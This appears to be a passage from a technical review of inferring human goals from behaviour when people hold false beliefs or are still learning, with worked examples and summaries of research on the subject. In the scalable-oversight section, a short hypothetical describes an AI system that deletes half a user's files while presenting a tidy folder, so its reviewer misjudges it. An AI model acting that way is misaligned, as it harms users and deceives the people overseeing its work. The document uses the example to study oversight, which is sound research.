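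A policy that changes during the recording violates the assumption that the user is *stationary*. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier methods for learning from uncertain or suboptimal people also make this assumption. If the user in the example spends equal time at each of the five beliefs from q = 0 to q = 1, they press the correct key in half of all trials. An observer who pools all the trials infers that the user has no goal, although the user wanted the right-hand target throughout and was pressing the correct key 88% of the time by the end.

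Finally, the goal may change. Someone who finds a drawing program awkward may settle for a simpler picture. Or they may still want the original picture and keep failing to draw it. A simple picture on the screen could result from either. The difference matters when judging whether a system is overriding what people want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes such overriding as pushing people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward. Applying that description requires knowing the reward separately from the behaviour.

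The observer's model may depend on the system even when the person doesn't adapt. *Modeling and Optimization of Human-Machine Interaction Processes via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Zheng and de Veciana, 2019) fits a causal entropy model to people's responses to a machine, such as a system that places advertisements. The model matches averages recorded under one machine policy. A system that shows only cheap products, for instance, provides no data on how people respond to expensive ones. If the designer then optimises the machine against this model, the new policy may rely on predictions about situations the data never covered.

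Zheng and de Veciana's algorithm therefore starts with a machine that might act at random, then repeats three steps: it collects data, estimates the user and optimises the machine. It stops when the estimate and the machine policy are consistent. The machine also gets a bonus for entropy, so that it keeps exploring. They tested the method only on synthetic data from a model of human decisions.

Collecting new data after each change keeps the predictions up to date, but it doesn't recover the user's goal. When the designer restores the keys in the example, new data would quickly show that the user presses the correct key 27% of the time. An observer who still assumes that the user fully understands the system would then change the inferred value of the right-hand target from 0.5 to −0.5, although the user's goal and beliefs have stayed the same.

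### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone is not enough to infer the user's mistakes together with the goal, which would otherwise be the obvious remedy. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's beliefs, habits and biases. Every reward function is compatible with any observed policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

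An assistant that knows only the behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward. As a result, its policy can do much worse than the best one, and this shortfall is called regret. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

Results of this kind usually go away if one prefers simple explanations, but here simplicity doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They describe three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

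- the person has no goal and just behaves this way;
- the person is perfectly rational and gets a reward for doing exactly what they do;
- the person is perfectly irrational and gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do.

A program can build each of these from the behaviour itself with a few extra instructions. A sensible account of someone's biases needs far more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

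Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image of nearly the same length, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. With the swapped keys, for example, a user who presses the wrong key 88% of the time may want the right-hand target and have missed the swap, or may want the left-hand target and know about it. Restoring the keys does not show which is true. If the user keeps pressing the same key, they may want the right-hand target and have believed all along that the keys were normal, or want the left-hand target and have believed all along that they were swapped.

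An observer who knows that the designer secretly made the swap can choose between them, because the user could not have known about the swap on the first press. That knowledge comes from outside the recorded behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers always need *normative assumptions*, which are extra assumptions about what people want or how they plan. People regularly agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

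The simplicity result assumes a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and support this with evidence that human judgements of rationality are varied and contingent. They also see room for methods that assume a little more than simplicity but less than noisy rationality. One such method, by Shah and colleagues, starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a biased person. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team found it difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge.

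### Which errors does each model tolerate?

In practice, observers assume a planner and hope that it is close enough to the real one. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the assumed model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too, given unlimited data. In their 2022 paper, they count the inferred reward as right if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order. The table gives the errors that each model tolerates when the observer has the right dynamics and discount factor.

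| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any noise that leaves every action possible and the best actions most likely | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann rule assumes that people's errors follow a Gumbel distribution. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, an observer using the rule will still learn what is best for people, given enough data, but may misjudge how strong their preferences are.

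The causal entropy model lacks this tolerance because it adds a bonus for having options. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person values a button at 3.5 and each of ten menu items at 4. With β at 1, they open the menu 62% of the time. An observer who assumes the causal model attributes log 10, or 2.3, of the menu's appeal to the number of items. The observer infers that each item is worth 1.8 less than the button, which is the opposite of the person's actual preference.

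*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for all three models, nearly correct dynamics do not guarantee a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that they would. The 2024 paper measures error with the *STARC distance*, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the dynamics are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

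The worn mouse shows how a small error in the assumed dynamics can mislead an assistant. Suppose that, on the last move of a task, a user doesn't care whether they push right or do nothing, and does each half the time. Pushes work 95% of the time, but the observer assumes 96%. One reward that fits the user's choices is 100 for a push that works and −2,400 for a push that fails. Under the assumed dynamics, a push averages 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 2,400 = 0. On the real mouse, it averages 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 2,400 = −25. Reversing both signs gives another reward that fits the choices, but a push then averages +25 on the real mouse. An assistant might therefore block every push if it learned the first reward, or encourage every push if it learned the second, although the user is indifferent.

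*Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Every policy keeps the same expected value under the dynamics used to calculate that average, so almost any sensible model of behaviour predicts the same behaviour before and after redistribution. Replacing the causal entropy model with a more realistic one would therefore not remove the problem.

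In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where a step to the right may carry it diagonally up or down instead of straight. One reward function rewards all three moves. Another penalises the straight move but rewards the diagonal ones enough to compensate. Both produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid, but on a dry grid the first would lead the agent to go right and the second to go left.

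A wrong discount factor causes a similar problem through potential shaping. If the reward for entering a cell rises by 90 and the reward for leaving it falls by 100, the two changes cancel for a user with γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.91, they make the detour through the cell worth 1 less, and multiplying both changes by 1,000 increases that loss to 1,000.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. In the swapped-keys example, users with q = 0.51 and q = 0.49 press the correct key 51% and 49% of the time, respectively, but an observer who assumes full understanding infers opposite goals for them. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward arbitrarily large without strengthening the person's preferences.

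### How much the worst case matters

A partly adapted user plans with one set of dynamics while the observer assumes another, so the theorem on wrong dynamics applies however close the user is to full understanding. The theorem rules out a guarantee of small errors, but it doesn't show that large errors are common. The mouse example needs a penalty of 2,400 for a push that fails, which few people would consider plausible. When only one target's value is unknown, as in the swapped-keys example, the observer infers a value of 0.98 instead of 1 for a user with q = 0.99.

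Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove the worst cases, provided that the true reward is still allowed. Not every restriction removes them, however. If rewards may depend only on the state and the action, redistribution alone cannot change them. Redistribution combined with potential shaping still can, and the reward then depends on the dynamics through the average potential of the next state.

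A stronger condition, which Rawat and Rust attribute to van der Laan and colleagues (2026), determines this kind of reward exactly. The observer must know some policy whose expected immediate reward is zero in every state, for example because leaving the mouse alone never brings a reward or a cost. This fixes the value of each state, and with it the reward. A small change in the assumed interface then changes the inferred reward only slightly, as long as no action is so rare that its log-probability becomes extreme. But the observer can still be wrong about what the user believes about the interface, and a large mistake about that still produces a large error.

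Hong and colleagues also reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they first prove that, when actions are continuous, a model of the person can be almost exactly right in every state and for every reward and still lead to the wrong inferred reward. The error, measured as squared distance, can be more than half the largest possible. This can happen even if the recorded actions are the ones the person was most likely to take.

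The proof uses a hypothetical person with a strange preference for the exact actions in the recording. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the recorded choice is 0.62. The hypothetical person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.62, but only if their reward parameter is close to zero. If the interval is narrow enough, this barely changes their overall behaviour, but it makes the recorded choice overwhelming evidence that the parameter is near zero. An observer using the ordinary model would miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist.

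Their positive result rules such people out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. As the reward parameter θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, once an increase in θ has started to make an action less likely, a further increase can't make it more likely again. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

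The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward parameter. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra log-loss from predicting the person with the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ instead of their real policy π*, averaged over the states they visit. Halving the extra log-loss therefore halves the bound on the average squared error.

For a false internal model, Hong and colleagues also bound the extra log-loss by

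$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and Δ_P is the largest gap between the dynamics that the person believes in and those that the observer assumes. This bound can be very loose. With γ at 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000.

In the swapped-keys example, the first bound holds but is not always useful. Suppose the observer assumes full understanding and knows that the value of the right-hand target lies between −1 and 1. At q = 0.75, the squared error is 0.25 and the bound is 0.84. At q = 0, the inferred goal is reversed and the squared error is 4, the largest possible, while the bound is about 7.3. At q = 0.5, partial adaptation makes the condition that the guarantee depends on fail, because the user presses each key half the time whatever they want.

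### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether the error stays moderate in practice. On three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal worth more, and the observer had to infer how much more. The controls sent the person in the wrong direction 30% of the time, but the person believed this happened less often. As the person underestimated this more, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually. It also rose gradually as simulated people became more short-sighted, and as simulated players of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, misjudged the power of their engines more.

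Some simulated players had also stopped training before they could play well. Hong and colleagues describe them as demonstrators who are still learning, but each one followed a fixed policy from a single stage of training. The test therefore covered the effect of incomplete skill, but not the effect of players improving during the recording.

Ten real people then played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all ten and used it as the true human policy. They tried assumed models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The more of the human policy a model contained, the more accurately it located the landing pad the player was aiming for.

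This supports the idea that better models of people give better reward estimates, but the test was favourable. Every improvement moved the model directly towards the right answer, whereas a real researcher may correct one bias and leave another in place. The observer also had only one number to infer in each task, so redistribution and shaping could not occur.

Skalse and Abate object to the theory behind these results. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and they don't establish when log-concavity holds, though they acknowledge that it fails in a simple navigation task. They also measure error by the distance between reward parameters. Two rewards near zero can be very close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite order, while a reward and a scaled-up copy of it can be far apart and rank them identically. Hong and colleagues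 chose the measure because some environments amplify even small errors, so no bound on performance is possible without knowing where someone will use the reward.

The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that holds for every possible reward, whereas Hong and colleagues look at average errors in problems with few unknowns. An observer who has to choose between a handful of targets faces the kind of problem Hong and colleagues consider. Skalse and Abate's analysis is closer to the situation of an observer who tries to learn everything a person values and then uses the result on a different system.

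How the observer models a person's mistakes may matter more than the mistakes themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates people with various biases and compares two observers, one that knows the bias and one that always assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. In random decision problems and a driving task, the harm from assuming the wrong model was far larger than the differences between biases. An observer that knows what a person misunderstands about an interface may therefore still be able to infer their goal well.

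### Adding beliefs and known goals

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies an observer who has an imperfect model of the dynamics and learns a reward from people's comparisons between pairs of trajectories. It separates the reward error caused by the imperfect model from the error caused by limited data. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the error from limited data, so reducing the rest requires a better model of the dynamics. The analysis covers mistakes in the observer's model, but not users who choose commands based on a false model of the dynamics.

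*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explicitly models the beliefs of people who judge an AI system instead of controlling it. A belief function maps what the person observes to a probability for each thing the system may have done. The person's judgement then reflects the average reward over these possibilities. For example, a reviewer may see a tidy folder and not suspect that the system deleted half the files. An observer who ignores the reviewer's beliefs would conclude from a high rating that the reviewer doesn't mind losing files.

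Another option is to learn how people behave from cases where the goal is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on demonstrations paired with the rewards behind them, so it needs no fixed assumption about how people choose. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, because the known rewards provide information that behaviour alone can't. In the swapped-keys example, a designer could tell people which target to aim for, record their presses and learn that a user at this stage of adaptation presses the correct key 73% of the time.

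The method requires training demonstrations from people who behave the same way as those whose goals it will infer. Recordings from before the swap would teach it that pressing the right key means wanting the right-hand target. Recordings from the first hour after the swap would match users' behavior less closely as they learned the new layout.

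## Can a goal be inferred from a user who is still learning the system?

A false belief about a system often lasts longer than a single task. A player who thinks a spacecraft falls more slowly than it does will brake too late over every landing pad. An observer can measure this belief while the player aims for a known pad, then account for it when inferring which pad the player has chosen later. This works as long as the belief stays the same. If the player is learning, each action reflects what they believed at that moment, so the observer also needs a model of how beliefs change.

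### Measuring a false belief

Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), assume that people choose well given their beliefs, which may be wrong. Their method, *inverse soft Q-learning*, uses tasks with known rewards to infer the dynamics that the user believes in, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the dynamics as given and infers the reward.

Suppose a cursor keeps sliding after the user lets go, and the user has to stop it on a target. Braking early works if the cursor slides, and braking late works if it doesn't. The user believes with probability p that it slides. In a practice task the target is worth 4, so braking early is worth 4p to the user and braking late is worth 4(1 − p). If β is 1, the log odds of braking late equal the difference between these values, 4(1 − 2p). A user who brakes late 88% of the time has log odds of about 2, so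 p is about 0.25.

In the next task the observer doesn't know what the target is worth, and the user brakes late 62% of the time. The log odds are 0.5, so if p is 0.25, the target is worth 1. An observer who assumed the user knew about the sliding would value the target at −0.5 and conclude that the user was trying to miss.

Longer tasks need more machinery. An observer can learn the real dynamics by noting which state follows each action, but the recording doesn't show which state the user expected. Inverse soft Q-learning gets at the expectation through soft Q-values. Each practice task i has its own values Q_i, because each has its own reward R_i, while all the tasks share one set of believed dynamics T. The values must satisfy the soft recursion under T, so the method measures how far they depart from it:

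$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big)$$

It then chooses T and all the Q_i together to minimise

$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_{i}\sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2 .$$

The first term is small when the model assigns high probability to the recorded actions D_i. The second term, weighted by ρ, penalises departures from the recursion.

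One practice task isn't enough to infer what a user believes about the system, because the observer could explain the user's behaviour by supposing that the user expects every action to lead straight to the target. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same action can't lead straight to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that users expect only outcomes that some action can really produce.

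One test of the method used simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid, where any of the 49 cells could be the target. The users had mixed up what the four direction keys did. The method inferred their beliefs more accurately as the number of practice tasks grew, and much more easily when a user had the same confusion in every cell. In another test, a simulated user controlled an object with inertia as if the object had none, and the method correctly inferred this belief.

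Reddy and colleagues also tested goal inference on the grid. Standard maximum causal entropy inference, which assumed that users knew the real keys, failed to learn the rewards. The same method recovered the rewards accurately when it used the beliefs learned from the practice tasks instead of the real dynamics. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time beat a random policy but did much worse than learning the beliefs first. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, since the practice tasks supply the missing information.

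### Twelve people land a spacecraft

To see whether real people have stable false beliefs of this kind, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance. Some began with the assisted rounds, so that improvement with practice would not favour either condition.

The method searched for settings of the game's physics under which players' unassisted play would have made the most sense. The best fit was a slower game with weaker forces than the real one. Players seemed to underestimate gravity, and they often hit the ground.

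Whenever a player fired an engine, the program used this inferred belief to compute the state the player expected the lander to reach next. It then chose the action that would bring the real lander closest to that state, and did not need data on which pad the player was aiming for.

Assisted players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also performed 84 actions a minute, compared with 18 on their own, which helped them keep the lander stable. Players rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

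| Statement | Alone | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

The rise in the second row was not statistically significant. The much larger rise in the first suggests that players felt the program was doing what they meant.

The improvement is only indirect evidence that the inferred belief was right, because nobody can directly observe what the players believed. Assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander may be easier to fly. The study didn't test a program that only slowed the lander down, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the lower speed. The study also measured how well people flew. The only evidence on whether an observer could infer users' goals came from simulated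 users.

The players seemed to share a belief. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, the program helped each player using a model fitted to earlier players' games, and fitting a model to the player's own games later gave the same result. A designer might therefore be able to measure a common misunderstanding once instead of setting practice tasks for every user.

Inverse soft Q-learning needs practice tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues note that it could in principle work without them, but finding the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult. The method also needs the user's beliefs about the system to stay fixed. They consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive. Players' ratings partly support this view, because unassisted players tended to disagree that they had improved. With assistance, the same people felt they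 improved a great deal. If their beliefs changed too, a model fitted to their unassisted play would gradually go out of date.

### When switching reveals a preference

Changing beliefs make a user harder to model, but they can make the user's goal easier to infer. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example with two buttons. Button A usually gives an apple and button B a banana, but sometimes the fruits are swapped. A person presses a button twice. An observer sees the presses and the fruit, and wants to know which fruit the person likes.

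If swaps happen half the time, the buttons are equally good. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either, so we can't infer what they want from their choices. We also can't infer it from the first choice of someone new to the buttons. But if they get an apple and press the same button again, they probably wanted an apple, and if they switch, they probably wanted a banana.

Suppose the liked fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and β is 1. After the first round, the newcomer values the button they pressed at the worth of the fruit it gave, and the untried button at 0. They therefore press the same button again 73% of the time if it gave the liked fruit and 27% of the time if it gave the other. The table shows how much the two rounds reveal about each person's preference, measured as mutual information, where 1 bit would identify the preference with certainty.

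| Chance of a swap | Person who knows the buttons | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 25% | 0.29 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 40% | 0.06 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.16 bits |

The newcomer reveals the same amount about their preference in every row, because their reaction depends only on the fruit they got. In the last row that reaction is a mistake, because both buttons are equally good and switching can't help. It reveals their preference only because they read too much into one chance result.

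Watching a user learn can even resolve the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, which adds bonuses and penalties that cancel out along a path. Giles and Chan tested this on a problem with four states and three actions, using four reward functions that differ only by shaping. A user who has finished learning behaves the same way under all four. But with β at 5, an observer watching a simulated learner became practically certain of the true reward function within 500 attempts.

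This works because a learner has tried only some of the actions and still values the rest at zero, so the shaping temporarily changes how the tried actions compare with the untried ones. The observer in this experiment knew that the learner's estimates started at zero. An observer who was wrong about the starting point could infer a different reward from the same early choices.

A learner can reveal more or less about the goal than a settled user does. On a simulated grid, learners were more informative than settled users when β was 2, and less informative when it was 10. In small randomly generated problems, a single attempt by a learner revealed less than one by a settled user, but 200 attempts by a learner revealed more than 200 by a settled user. A settled user's attempts all give evidence about which route is best, while a learner responds to a different experience each time, including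 bad routes that a settled user would rarely take.

### The cost of ignoring learning

An observer benefits from all this only if it models the user's learning. Giles and Chan tested what happens when it doesn't, using a five-by-five grid with a hole and two rewarding cells, where steps sometimes slipped sideways. Each rewarding cell could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 25 candidate rewards. Each candidate started with a probability of 4%.

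The simulated user learned by *Q-learning*. After each attempt, it updated its estimate of the value of every action it had taken, using the reward it received and its current estimate of the next state's value. After 181 attempts, an observer who assumed the user was noisily rational and had finished learning gave the true reward a probability just over 4%. Inference was about as poor when the observer assumed that a user who had finished learning was still learning.

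When the observer ignored learning, the learner's earliest attempts were the most misleading, and the inference improved as the learner's behaviour settled. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Rehearsal makes the standard model more accurate, but it also leaves out the period in which a learner may reveal the most.

The exact learning rule an observer assumed mattered less than whether it modeled learning at all. Giles and Chan varied a number λ that sets how a learner judges an action. At λ = 0, the learner relies on its estimate for the next state, as in Q-learning. At λ = 1, it adds up all the rewards that followed. When the learner's λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. Only with the worst mismatches did an observer do about as badly as one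 that ignored learning.

However, these rules belong to one family, and the observer always had the correct β and starting estimates. Giles and Chan used only simulated people because they could not know a real person's reward and learning rule well enough to check the inference. They leave open whether real people learn in a similar way.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

Wrong inferences do more harm once a machine acts on them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who doesn't yet know what they like. In a *multi-armed bandit*, someone repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose average rewards they have to discover. In the assisted version, the person asks for an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or a different one. The person sees the reward, but the robot sees only the requests.

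Helping someone who is no longer learning is easy in theory. If they request the best arm more often than any other, the robot can always pull the arm they have requested most. The average number of mistakes it makes then stays below a fixed limit, however long the task lasts.

The same robot can keep a learner from finding the better option. Suppose a person knows that one arm pays out half the time but doesn't know that a new one pays out 80% of the time. They try the new arm once and get nothing. If they always ask for the arm with the best results so far, they will never ask for the new one again. The robot infers from the repeated requests that the familiar arm is better and keeps pulling it. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and robot like these can end up using the worse arm forever.

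A robot that expects the person to be learning can prevent this by occasionally pulling each arm itself, so that the person sees rewards they would have missed. The rest of the time, it pulls the arm the person has requested most often. If the robot explores less and less often but never stops, the average loss per round shrinks to zero, as long as the person requests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other.

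Chan and colleagues then trained robots to help simulated people with five learning rules:

- *ε-greedy* people usually ask for the arm with the best average so far and sometimes pick at random.
- *Win-stay, lose-shift* people ask for the same arm after a reward and for another after a failure.
- *Thompson sampling* people ask for each arm as often as they think it likely to be the best.
- *Upper-credible-limit* people favour arms that might turn out to be very good, with some noise.
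- *Gittins index* people follow a rule that is close to optimal without any help.

Each task had four arms and lasted 50 rounds, with a reward of 0 or 1 in each round. The table shows how much the robot changed the person's total reward.

| Person's learning rule | Robot knows the rule | Robot assumes a settled person |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
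| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Help that ignored learning was worse than no help for every rule except the upper-credible-limit rule. That exception weakens the case against such help for real people, because it is the one rule here that researchers have used to model human behaviour in bandit tasks. Even with that rule, a robot that knew the rule provided almost twice the benefit of one that ignored learning. The loss for the Gittins index in the first column comes from imperfect training, since the robot could have avoided it by granting every request.

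Assuming the wrong learning rule could also do harm. A robot trained to help Thompson-sampling people reduced an ε-greedy person's reward by 2.18, though a robot trained on ε-greedy people helped all four imperfect learners. Chan and colleagues compared five rules that differ in kind, not just in the value of one number, which is probably why they found less tolerance for a wrong rule than Giles and Chan did.

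The person who learns best alone isn't necessarily the easiest to help. Someone who follows win-stay, lose-shift never settles on the best arm, because they switch after every failure. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last pull was rewarded, so it can plan as if it saw the rewards itself. With help, simulated people who followed this strategy fell short of the best arm's expected reward by 3.5 over the whole task, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learners. Across the simulated people, the shortfall with help was smaller when their first few requests carried more information about the best arm.

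### Working backwards from an improvement

In these experiments, the observer either tried each candidate reward in a model of learning or trained on many simulated examples. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, calculate a reward directly from two successive policies of someone who is getting better. They assume that the learner makes a *soft policy improvement*. The learner first works out the soft Q-values of the old policy π₁, meaning what each action would be worth if they carried on as before. They then adopt a new policy π₂ that favours the better actions:

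$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

Here α is the weight on entropy, or 1/β. If the observer knows both policies, α, γ and the dynamics, then the following reward explains the step:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)$$

Jacq and colleagues prove that the inferred reward differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. The first term of the inferred reward is the one an observer would use for a settled user. The second corrects for the learner having judged the next state by their old behavior, and it disappears when the policy stops changing.

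The two-move cursor task illustrates the correction. The cursor starts two cells to the left of icon B, which is worth 1, and α is 1. After improving once, a user who had been pushing at random makes their first push to the right 62% of the time. If they do, they push right again 73% of the time. Adding up the formula along each path gives −0.67 for the path to B and −1.67 for each of the other three. The difference of 1 equals the true reward. Without the correction, the path to B would appear worth only 0.88 more than the paths that start to the left.

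In a small grid world, the formula recovered a perfect reward from a single policy improvement. The random policy scored −19.7 and the improved one 0.72, but an agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the maximum. An observer can therefore outperform the person it learned from, which it would not do by copying their behaviour.

When the observer had to estimate the policies from samples of 1,000 moves, it beat the learner's best policy on average for three of the four kinds of learning. For the fourth, Q-learning, it scored 3.65 against the learner's 3.99, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. In all four cases the observer assumed an α of 0.7 when the true value was 0.3, so the method tolerated some errors in the model.

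Jacq and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots. They scored the observer on a scale where 0 is the performance of the learner's first observed policy and 1 is that of its last. The observer scored 1.54 with a robot arm, 1.40 with a running robot and 1.53 with a four-legged one. With a one-legged hopper it scored −0.99, far worse than the learner at the start. The hopper often fell early in training, and the researchers suspect that the method assigned reward to lying on the ground.

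The method also gets its data in a form that people don't provide, because the learner's policy changed only between samples. Jacq and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is harder if the learner updates after every action, as a person might. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) keeps the same setting but assumes that each policy change is a small step in the direction that most increases the return. The observer still receives separate recordings for each policy.

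### What learning is guaranteed to reveal

Each of these methods assumes a particular way of learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer under much weaker assumptions. One is that the person is a *no-regret* learner. Regret is the total reward lost by not taking the best action every time. A no-regret learner can learn in any way, as long as the average regret per choice shrinks to zero.

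The observer can then find the best action by predicting that it's whatever the person did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these predictions lose at most 1 more in total than the person does, because they repeat the person's actions one step later. In a task with many states, the observer remembers the last action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

The observer can't always infer the full reward. Someone who presses button A every time has no regret if A is worth 1 and the other buttons are worth nothing, or if all the buttons are equally good. Watching for longer doesn't separate these explanations, so for any method the observer uses, there is some no-regret learner for whom the method's average error never shrinks. For the same reason, the observer can't predict how often a noisily rational person with the same preferences would choose each button.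 Knowing only the best action also helps little in a new environment, where that action may not be available.

This result concerns methods that must work for every no-regret learner. The observer can do much better if they know the learning rule and it involves enough exploration. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows how to estimate every option's average reward from the choices alone. One learner in the paper tries all the options in turn and drops an option once it is clearly worse than the best. It drops worse options sooner, so the observer can estimate how much worse an option is from when the learner drops it.

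Their estimate of the gap is twice the learner's margin of error at that moment. In a task of 10,000 rounds, the standard version of the rule gives

$$\text{gap} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{2 \log 10{,}000}{n}},$$

where n is how often the learner tried the option. An option that the learner drops after about 300 tries is 0.5 worse than the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. One that lasts for about 1,840 tries is 0.2 worse. Few people would be so patient. If the observer doesn't know how cautious the learner is, the method still gives the relative sizes of the gaps.

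Guo and colleagues also describe a learner that reveals almost nothing about the rewards. It tries options at random for a fixed time and then sticks with the one that did best. It has no regret in the long run, but the length of the trial period doesn't depend on the rewards, so its choices show only which option did best. Even for an ideal learner, how precisely an observer can estimate the rewards depends on how often the learner tries the worse options, so the observer learns most from people who take longest to stop choosing them.

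The observer may also want to know what the learner believed while learning. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) aims to infer the decision-maker's beliefs at every step together with the true rewards. Its motivating application is allocating donor organs, where knowledge of what makes a good match can change over the years.

The second assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* is that the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates that approach the true rewards over time. Such a person never stops trying the worse options, so every option's share of the choices eventually reflects its value. The observer can simply average. If p(a) is the share of choices so far that went to option a, out of k options, the inferred reward is

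$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b} \log p(b)\Big) + \frac{\sigma}{k}.$$

The observer has to fix σ, the sum of all the rewards, in advance, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the choices. The observer also has to know β.

Suppose a person picks A over B half the time in their first 100 choices, before they know anything, and 80% of the time from then on. The true advantage of A is 1.39 if β is 1. Without sampling noise, averaging would give these results:

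| Choices so far | Share of A | Inferred advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 10,000 | 79.7% | 1.37 |

The uninformed choices stay in the average, but their weight shrinks as more choices are added. An observer who averages therefore waits for the learning period to become negligible, while the other methods use that period as evidence.

The proven bound is much looser than the table's figures. After 10,000 choices, it allows an error of more than 0.5 in each reward at 95% confidence, although the true rewards are only 0.69 and −0.69 if σ is 0. The bound is even looser when the person rarely picks some option, and it applies only once they have tried every option.

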